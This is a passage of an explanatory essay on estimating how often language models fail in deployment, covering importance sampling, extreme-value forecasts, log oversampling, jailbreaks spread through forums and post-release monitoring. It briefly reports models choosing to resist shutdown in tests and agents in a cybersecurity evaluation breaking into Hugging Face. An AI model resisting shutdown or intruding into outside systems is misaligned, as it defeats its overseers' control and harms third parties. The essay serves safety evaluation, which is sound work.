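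A probability for one wording therefore says little about how often a model will fail when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words. Angell and colleagues instead estimate F(x) for many prompts and use the results to forecast the worst prompt in a new set. If the new prompts come independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of n prompts has an elicitation probability above τ is

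1 − [share of prompts with F(x) ≤ τ]ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of the tested prompts have an elicitation probability above 10%, a set of 300 new prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one such prompt.

The researchers estimated the share from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and used it to forecast the other 70%. The forecasts were close at several thresholds. However, the researchers split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The test therefore covered new wordings of familiar requests, which are easier to forecast than new requests. The formula also cannot estimate the share for thresholds above the highest probability in the tested group, which would require extrapolation with extreme-value theory.

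The forecast also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. A reworded benchmark of harmful requests isn't a sample of what users type. Angell and colleagues suggest building a model of ordinary users' prompts and estimating failure rates from it, but leave this to future work.

### Rare outputs under a known input distribution

Research on weighting prompts started with cases in which p(x) is known by construction. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied very small language models with one, two or four layers. They defined eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words drawn according to their frequency. They drew each token independently, so an input's probability was the product of its tokens' probabilities.

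Wu and Hilton asked how often a random input would lead a language model to output one particular token. The models always output the most likely next token, so only the input was random. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured those probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and input distribution. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for direct sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

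Two versions of importance sampling were tested. The first considers each position separately and samples a token more often there if it tends to raise the score of the target output. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find tokens that raise the score only when they appear together. The first worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

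Both did better than a second family of methods, which don't search for an input that produces the rare output. These methods run ordinary inputs, record the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally), fit a distribution to them, and extrapolate to the rare output. Wu and Hilton think this family is still worth developing, because finding an input that produces an output can be much harder than estimating the output's probability. For example, nobody can find an input for which the SHA-256 hash function, a standard scrambling procedure, gives a chosen 256-bit output, but we can estimate the probability that a random input gives that output as 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

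Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and distributions and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs. If no sampled input produces the output, every term in the weighted sum is zero.

Zeros also made the methods hard to compare. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate by the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate, with the formula

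r − ln r − 1.

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, where lower is better. An estimate of zero makes r infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with constants fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't know in practice. Parulekar and Liu use a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

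They also applied adaptive multilevel splitting to the activations, with a score that measures how far the target token is ahead of or behind the best alternative. This largely avoids estimates of zero and doesn't require knowing the probability of any text.

The best method depended on how errors were penalized. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, splitting beat all the older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the best of them on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the best extrapolation method from Wu and Hilton's study did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. A tester who is mainly worried about missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it.

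Splitting on activations also requires a natural distribution, and Parulekar and Liu have to fit one. As with the cut-in data, the problem is that ordinary inputs determine the fit, while the estimate depends on its extremes. Some of those extreme activations may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu attribute some of their worst underestimates to the fitted distribution. They also note that their results cover only tiny models, independent tokens and single-token outputs, not natural prompts.

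### Why a red-team prompt has no known frequency

Wu and Hilton observe that any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling method if the tester can compute the ratio p(x)/q(x). For real prompts, the tester usually knows neither p(x) nor q(x). An optimiser that keeps rewriting its prompts doesn't provide q(x), the probability that it would produce a given prompt. The prompts it finds rarely appear in the logs, so p(x) is hard to estimate from them.

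If a prompt doesn't appear among 10 million logged turns, the rule of three puts its frequency at no more than 3 in 10 million. If none of the prompts on a fixed list of 1,000 appears, the same limit applies to their combined frequency. But the listed prompts stand for countless similar ones that users might write, and the tester needs the frequency of all of those.

Prompts could be counted in groups that share a meaning, but a group's frequency isn't enough to calculate how much it adds to the failure rate without knowing how users phrase their requests. Suppose that one turn in a million asks for the same thing as a certain red-team prompt. If users' wordings have the same elicitation probability as the original xenophobia request, 1.3 in 10 million, these turns add almost nothing to the failure rate. If the probability is instead 28%, as it is for the worst rewording, they add 0.28 failures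 per million turns.

A language model can assign a probability to any prompt, but that probability is a poor estimate of p(x) because it describes how the model would continue a document, based on training data that consist largely of text nobody typed into a chatbot. It also shrinks with every extra token, so a long-winded request can get a far lower probability than a short one even if users write both equally often. Small errors multiply from token to token, as they do over the steps of a driving episode.

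When people copy a prompt from one another, its probability under a language model no longer indicates how often it is sent. For example, a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards) may contain a string of gibberish that has a negligible probability under any language model. If somebody posts it on a popular forum, thousands of people may paste it into a chatbot the next day.

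Training a generative model on logged prompts would be better, and Wu and Hilton suggest using such a model as the input distribution. A tester could then compute p(x) for any prompt, sample from a distorted version of the model and weight the results. This would be equivalent to a naturalistic driving environment and have the same weakness. The weights would correctly recover the failure rate for prompts drawn from the original model, but users might write dangerous prompts more or less often than the model generates them.

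### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

A tester who can't compute p(x) or q(x) may still be able to estimate their ratio. The tester mixes equal numbers of logged prompts and red-team prompts and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If c(x) is the probability that prompt x came from the log, an ideal classifier gives

c(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), so c(x)/(1 − c(x)) = p(x)/q(x).

The right-hand side is the importance weight. This technique, density-ratio estimation, works well when the two sets overlap. A company might use it to reweight prompts from the public WildChat collection so that they resemble its own recent traffic.

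Red-team prompts overlap much less with the logs. Suppose the tester has a million prompts of each kind, and 300,000 red-team prompts but only 30 logged prompts concern a certain dangerous topic. A good classifier would give prompts on this topic a weight of about 30/300,000, or 1/10,000. The topic's natural frequency can be estimated only from those 30 logged prompts, so the relative error is at least 18%, as it would be from simply counting them. The 30 prompts also give little information about which wordings are common within the topic.

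If the log contains no prompts on the topic, the true weight could be anything from zero to about 1/100,000. The classifier will still output a number, but it will be based on extrapolation rather than data. The tester can conclude that the topic accounts for at most 3 turns in a million, which gives an upper bound on its contribution to the failure rate, not an estimate.

Classifiers may also separate the two sets by format rather than content. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort real conversations from traditional tests, its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features, such as exam-style questions. A classifier that learns such features will give a red-team prompt a tiny weight because of its format, even if users often ask for the same thing in a different one.

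Even a set of real prompts doesn't show how often failures occur in use if nobody recorded how the prompts were chosen. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, have no stated probability of selection. To estimate real failure rates from results on these prompts, Williams and colleagues used three earlier models to fit a line for each behaviour, relating the logarithm of the failure rate on the prompts to the logarithm of the real rate. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the measured rate was 11.4. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and the method assumes that the same relation will hold for the next model.

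### Oversampling the logs

A tester who has the logs can avoid these problems by setting and recording the probability of selecting each logged turn. Suppose the log has 10 million turns, and a score that costs little to compute, perhaps from a small classifier, flags 1% of them as suspicious. The tester randomly picks 50,000 of the 100,000 flagged turns and 50,000 of the other 9.9 million, then checks them all with a grader that costs more per turn. The grader finds 25 failures in the flagged sample and none in the other.

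Each flagged turn had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so each of those failures stands for two in the log. Each unflagged turn had a chance of 1 in 198, so a failure there would have stood for 198. The estimate is

(25 × 2 + 0 × 198)/10,000,000 = 5 per million turns.

This is ordinary importance sampling with weights of 0.02 for flagged turns and 1.98 for unflagged ones. It doesn't require knowing the probability of any particular text, because the log already contains the prompts in their natural proportions. The same design works for deployment simulation if the score uses only the conversation prefix, since the candidate model then needs to answer only the selected prefixes.

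The relative error is about 20% if we count only the 25 flagged failures. The same number of turns chosen at random rather than by score would contain half a failure on average, and finding 25 failures by direct counting would take 5 million turns.

The estimate is least certain for the unflagged turns. The tester found no failures among 50,000 of them, but by the rule of three, up to 60 per million could still be failures. Because unflagged turns make up 99% of the log, they could add about 59 failures per million turns to the 5 that the tester estimated. A simple random sample of 100,000 turns with no failures would have given an upper limit of 30 per million. Oversampling flagged turns improves the estimate of failures among them, but here it gives a worse limit on failures among unflagged turns. To lower that limit to 5 per million, the tester would have to grade about 600,000 unflagged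 turns without finding a failure, as many as direct counting needs for the same limit.

Even a few missed failures remove most of the benefit. If one unflagged turn in a million is a failure, the true rate is about 6 per million. In 19 experiments out of 20, the tester finds no unflagged failures and reports about 5 per million. In the other one, a single unflagged failure adds nearly 20 per million to the estimate. Across all experiments, the relative error is about 76% rather than 20%, and the design needs about a third as many turns as direct counting rather than a fiftieth.

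The tester could have divided the work better by grading fewer flagged turns and more unflagged ones. Flagged turns in this example fail 500 times as often as unflagged ones, so by the square-root rule for partly random outcomes, the tester should select each flagged turn about 22 times as often as each unflagged one, rather than 99 times. Grading about 18,000 flagged turns and 82,000 unflagged ones lowers the relative error from 76% to 64%. But to calculate this split, the tester would have to guess the failure rate among unflagged turns.

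A more promising approach is to measure how many failures the score misses. If users have reported 60 failures and the score flags all of them, with 95% confidence it misses at most 5% of failures of the kind that users report. That would leave the estimate close to 5 per million. This bound doesn't cover failures that users don't notice, such as a convincing invented fact, and a score based on obvious signs of trouble may miss them too.

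The tester could combine weighted answers with this kind of sampling. For each selected prompt, the tester would use an altered copy of the model to estimate the elicitation probability, instead of sampling one ordinary answer, and divide the estimate by the prompt's probability of selection. This would help most if the risk comes from many prompts that each have a tiny chance of a bad answer. If a few unusual prompts cause most of the failures, the tester still has to find those prompts in the log.

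### Whether anyone has done it

No one appears to have published a failure rate for a language model based on such a sample of its logs. Williams and colleagues leave the idea to future work. They have in mind failures such as a catastrophic one that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

The technique is well established. Meta uses it to estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules. If violations were more common in Facebook Groups than in the main Feed, Meta would sample views in Groups at a higher rate. Meta also warns that very rare violations require very large samples.

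*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) applies the method to police reports of road crashes, using a model that detects mentions of pregnancy. To measure the model's error rate, the researchers checked a sample that deliberately included many reports classified with low confidence. They then weighted each checked report by the inverse of its probability of selection. In the main part of the sample, 174 checked reports represent about 6,800. The researchers found no false alarms, but their error range allows for any that the sample missed, just as the tester in the example has to allow for failures among unflagged turns.

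Recording the selection probabilities is essential. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of how people express grievances in online posts, samples both sentences that a word list flags and sentences that it doesn't, and notes that pooling the two in arbitrary proportions "estimates no well-defined quantity".

The closest example with chatbot logs is *RealCompanion* (2026), which studies messages that a chatbot can understand only by remembering something from much earlier. It uses one set of messages drawn in natural proportions and another enriched with messages likely to need memory, and reports the results separately. The first set gives the natural frequency of messages that need memory (3.4%), and the second provides enough cases for a precise comparison. The paper also reports that a message and its immediate surroundings don't reliably show whether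 it needs memory. A failure score that takes little compute could be unreliable for the same reason, since whether an answer is deceptive may depend on something said fifty messages earlier.

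## What fails when past usage does not represent the risk

A tester who samples prompts from a log, with or without weights, learns how often a model fails in conversations like the logged ones. Treating that figure as the future failure rate requires four premises:

1. The log is large enough to contain the failures that matter.
2. Future users will do much the same things as past users.
3. Users don't change what they type in response to the model's weaknesses.
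4. The activity that could do harm is in the log.

For ordinary chat and fairly common failures, the premises held well enough that OpenAI's forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. When a premise fails, the tester can usually still make a weaker claim than a failure rate.

### Failures rarer than the log

Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing it. If the tester finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 per million, which is 30 times the true rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) says that language models in use answer billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, this failure would happen about 100 times daily, and the tester's upper limit would allow 3,000.

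Jones and colleagues try to predict such failures before any of them occurs. They measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt produces a harmful answer. A prompt that does so once in 10,000 tries and one that does so once in a billion will both look safe if each is tried only once. The elicitation probability is like the smallest distance between two cars, which shows how close a harmless test came to a crash. The researchers extrapolate from the highest probabilities in a small test to the even higher ones that should turn up among many more prompts.

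They first convert each elicitation probability p to a score that rises with p:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, says that the maximum of a large sample follows one of three distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the one called the Gumbel distribution. The share S of prompts that score above ψ then falls exponentially at the top end:

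ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they set S to 1/n, solve for the score and convert it back to a probability Q(n). This gives

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k), with k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a).

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts. On the fitted line, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability Q above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a Q above one in 100,000. So when the number of prompts grows tenfold, −ln Q falls from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 1.2. Two more tenfold increases, with the same factor each time, bring it to 8.0, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should fail about once in 3,000 answers.

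The forecast depends heavily on the slope of the line. If the line had put one prompt in 1,000 above 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the forecast would have been 1 in 60. Only ten scores determine the slope, so luck in the choice of test prompts can change the forecast a lot, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

The researchers' prompts came from a model, not from users. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. They discarded prompts that already contained the key information. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specified harmful sentence,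 which they could calculate without sampling responses.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was a factor of about 100 with 100 test prompts and about 20 with 1,000. For the averages to be this high when 72% of forecasts were off by at most a factor of ten, the other 28% must typically have been off by a factor of more than 2,000. Many of these larger errors presumably concern tiny probabilities, because forecast and true probability differed by less than 0.02 on average.

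Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later prompt did, their forecast predicted this 75% of the time, a figure that doesn't count false alarms. Another experiment used instructions for setting up an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine, rather than attacks. For the worst of these prompts, the researchers forecast the probability that Claude would choose a misaligned answer, such as resisting a shutdown, in a two-option question. The average error was 0.05, although they caution that a model may act differently in open-ended tasks.

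All of these forecasts extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries too, but extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to a billion would span six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked a forecast over that range.

The method also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the researchers split one set of prompts at random. For a real product, they suggest testing on past usage or on conversations from a small trial release.

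A plain random sample of past usage wouldn't work for rare topics. If one logged prompt in 100,000 asks for dangerous instructions, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing such a prompt. The ten highest scores would almost certainly come from prompts about something else, and extending the line through them would show little about the dangerous requests. It would be better to take all the logged prompts on the topic and forecast the worst result among a larger number of such prompts. That could work if users send many similar requests, each with a small chance of a harmful answer. It can't predict failures from kinds of prompts missing from the log.

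A tester who doesn't want to extrapolate can still use the upper bound. They can claim with 95% confidence that there are at most 3 failures per million conversations like these, provided the grader would have recognised the failure.

### New uses

A car's crash rate in one city can be badly wrong for another, and a log of past conversations may likewise not represent later ones. Williams and colleagues write that future conversations could differ from past ones because of new products, world events, connections to other companies' software, changes in privacy rules, and the seasons.

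Usage can change noticeably even without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from that model to the next. For the misbehaviours that varied most, the change between models was the larger of the two. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during these months, so users weren't the only cause of the variation. Williams and colleagues now suspect that sampling only the latest conversations would have given better forecasts than sampling from a long period.

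However, old conversations can remain useful for years. Sheahan and Carroll used public conversations that were two to three years old to rank five OpenAI models on each of 18 kinds of misbehaviour, then ranked them again by their rates of that misbehaviour in real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation. People evidently still ask chatbots many of the same things, although agents rarely appear in conversations that old.

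If only the proportions of each kind of use change, the tester can predict the new overall failure rate by reweighting the rates from the old log. Suppose that chat made up 98% of last year's turns and had 10 failures per 100,000, while coding made up 2% and had 200 per 100,000. The overall rate was 13.8 per 100,000. If coding grows to 40% of turns, the rate becomes 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 200, or 86 per 100,000, although the model hasn't changed. The prediction requires a good forecast of the new proportions and a stable failure rate within each kind of use.

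Reweighting doesn't help with a use that the log lacks. Suppose that the developer lets the model make payments for users, and that payments will account for a share s of future turns. The new failure rate is

μ_new = (1 − s) · μ_logged + s · μ_payments.

The old log contains no information about μ_payments, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If s is 1% and μ_logged is 13.8 per 100,000, the overall rate could be anywhere from 13.7 to about 1,014 per 100,000. Car testers face the same problem if their recordings come from a city without trams, because reweighting the recordings can't add trams to them. Williams and colleagues accept that even oversampling risky conversations wouldn't be enough if old prompts don't bring out the dangers of a new ability.

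Releasing the new ability to a small group first gives the tester a log that includes it. If 100,000 payment turns produce no failures, μ_payments is at most 3 per 100,000, and payments add at most 0.03 per 100,000 to the overall rate. These bounds assume that people in the trial use payments as everyone else will, but they may be more careful or more expert. Jones and colleagues also note that a trial doesn't account for changes over time.

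When usage changes, a measured failure rate still holds for the traffic that was sampled, and Williams and colleagues say their forecasts should be read as conditional on that traffic. For example, "about 14 failures per 100,000 turns, on conversations from January to March, without payments" remains true whatever users do in April. Readers can then judge how similar the new situation is to the sampled one.

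### Users who look for weaknesses

In the driving studies, p(x) describes how other drivers behave, and with few exceptions they don't know or care where the software is weak. A ladder is no more likely to fall off a truck when the car behind has trouble recognising ladders. But people who want a chatbot to break its rules try different prompts, keep the ones that work and often share them, so the frequency of a prompt depends on whether it works.

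Public logs contain evidence of this. *WildChat* (2024), a paper on a public collection of chatbot conversations, reports that many of the jailbreak prompts in the collection are exact copies of prompts circulating online. For the most successful of the seven most prominent prompts, an automatic filter flagged 71% of the replies as harmful.

Take a prompt that makes a model give dangerous instructions half the time. At first, users send it once in 100 million turns. Then somebody posts it on a popular forum, and its frequency rises to 1 in 10,000:

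| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the prompt | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Elicitation probability | 50% | 50% |
| Failures per million turns | 0.005 | 50 |
| Failures per day, at a billion turns a day | 5 | 50,000 |

The model is the same in both columns, but the failure rate from this prompt rises by a factor of 10,000 after publication. A log of 10 million turns from before publication has only a 10% chance of containing the prompt. Even if the prompt appeared once, the tester would estimate its frequency as 1 in 10 million and underestimate the later failure rate by a factor of 1,000.

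This dependence also distorts comparisons between models. A log from an old model contains many attacks that worked on it, since people repeat those. If the developer trains a new model to refuse them, a simulation with the old log will correctly show that they no longer work. But users will look for prompts that work on the new model, and few of those will be in the log. The forecast for deliberate misuse is therefore likely to be too low, unless the new model is so much harder to break that most people give up.

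### The same dispute about terrorism

Risk analysts have argued over a similar problem since at least 2008. American agencies set priorities for protection against terrorism by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the damage if it does. The first of these is a kind of exposure model. The Department of Homeland Security's 2006 bioterrorism assessment used probabilistic risk analysis, a family of methods developed for engineered systems.

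A National Research Council committee reviewed that assessment in its 2008 report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, and concluded that event trees, which break an attack into steps and give each a probability, aren't enough on their own to model intelligent adversaries. Cox (2008) likewise argues in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that assigning probabilities directly to an intelligent opponent's actions can give ambiguous or mistaken estimates. He recommends that the defender instead work out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then pick the defence with the best outcome for the defender.

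Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend the use of probabilities. They propose estimating the probability of each attack from the present defences and what analysts know about the terrorists, and revising it after every new defence. They see no fundamental difference between these estimates and those for natural disasters, which also depend on current knowledge. But they concede that it's almost impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, so they suggest showing decision-makers both the old and revised estimates.

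They also argue that using words instead of numbers doesn't avoid the problem. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of the senior analysts had in mind a 65% chance, but the State Department took the phrase to mean considerably less. When he asked his colleagues what chance they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although all of them had agreed to the wording.

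Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that estimating the likelihood of an attack can change that likelihood. Suppose that defenders rank five attacks by likelihood and the attacker knows the ranking. The attacker may avoid the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, and so choose the third. The ranking is then wrong because the defenders made it. If the attacker instead chooses whichever attack the defenders consider most likely to succeed, any ranking will come true, even a random one.

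Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. An attacker who learns nothing more will choose B, so the standard analysis says to defend only against B. But an attacker who can find out in advance whether B would work will switch to A if it wouldn't. Brown and Cox's numbers give these expected deaths:

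| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Defend only against B | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work (choosing A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The defender doesn't know which row applies. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. Here that means defending against both, which limits expected deaths to at most 144,000 instead of 342,000.

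A person attacking a chatbot can do this kind of research in seconds by sending a prompt and reading the reply. A developer who blocks only the attacks common in the log is much like the defender who protects only against B. The log shows which attacks people preferred under the old defences, but attackers can test the new defences before choosing again.

After Ezell and a colleague objected in a letter, Brown and Cox added in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't account for knowledge that only the attacker has. They also warned against trusting a model because it did well on past data. An evaluation of an American crisis-warning system had found that simple models came close to the system's target of 80% accuracy largely by assuming that each country would stay as it was. Such a model can miss every conflict that starts or ends and still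 score well, because most countries don't change from one period to the next. The no-change forecast for GPT-5.4, which did about as well as the simulation on average, has the same weakness, since it can't predict a misbehaviour that the previous model never showed.

Ezell and colleagues' advice to keep revising the estimate seems more practical for chatbots than for terrorism. Terrorist attacks are rare, so analysts have few events to learn from, while a large chatbot company can count attempted jailbreaks every day. If a published prompt suddenly becomes common, the company can notice and block it. Brown and Cox's objection still applies when someone finds a working prompt and tells nobody, or when a failure is so harmful that the developer can't wait for the first few cases.

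### A success rate per attempt

When attackers respond to the defences, a tester can still measure how often an attempt succeeds and leave the number of attempts open. If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − r)^N.

With a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the result depends almost entirely on how many attempts people make:

| Attempts | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
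|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 million | 100 | almost 100% |

The developer can present these rows as scenarios without claiming to know which will happen, and can calculate the figures without a usage log. If an attacker sends the same prompt repeatedly, r is that prompt's elicitation probability, which testers can estimate by weighting the model's answers.

If the attempts use different prompts, the formula becomes 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of prompt i and Π is the product over all prompts. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk, and found that it can be high even if every prompt has a low elicitation probability. When they used 1,000 test prompts to forecast the aggregate risk for up to 500,000 attempts, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

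The success rate applies only to the kind of attempt the tester measured. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt, but a real attacker may learn from each refusal and do better on the next try. A tester could instead measure the success rate per hour of work by a skilled person, which allows for learning. That figure would still go out of date when someone discovers a better technique.

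### Activity outside the log

Some potentially harmful activity never appears in customers' conversations. Developers run models as agents inside their own companies, and they test new models on difficult tasks before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as the evaluation organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). A forecast based on ChatGPT conversations wouldn't cover an event like this, however many conversations the tester sampled.

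One remedy is to log the other activity too, which OpenAI has partly done. Williams and colleagues tested their tool simulator on coding tasks from the company's own staff because they consider it essential to assess internal use before it begins. But they sampled only tasks for which they had a full record of the code. Tasks without one may have involved different systems and risks.

A company decides how many evaluations and agents it runs internally, so it doesn't have to guess the amount of exposure as it does with customer traffic. If it knows the failure rate per run, it can multiply that by the number of planned runs to predict the number of failures. The failure rate is harder to estimate, because a new evaluation may give a stronger model a task that no earlier model has attempted.

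Developers have no usable logs of some other activity. When a company offers a model for download, people can run it on their own computers, and the company gets no record of what they do. A company that doesn't offer its model for download may still have customers whose conversations it can't use, such as the enterprise and API customers missing from OpenAI's study. It can presumably count those customers' requests for billing, so it would know their share of activity but not their failure rate. The overall failure rate could then lie anywhere in a wide range, as with payments.

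A company that can monitor activity but not predict it can still promise to detect failures after release. Suppose a monitor checks a random tenth of all activity and detects 80% of the failures in that sample. It then detects 8% of all failures, so on average 12.5 failures will occur up to and including the first one detected. The first detection would take about three hours for the chatbot failure that occurs 100 times a day, and about six years for a failure among internal agents that occurs twice a year. Checking every run would reduce the six years to seven or eight months.

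This kind of detection always comes after at least one failure. To get an earlier warning, Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among the prompts users actually send. A rising maximum would show that the model is getting closer to a failure, and their formula could estimate how much longer the risk will stay low. They propose this as an extension and haven't tried it on live traffic. A company would also need access to the prompts, so the method couldn't cover a model that people run on their own computers.
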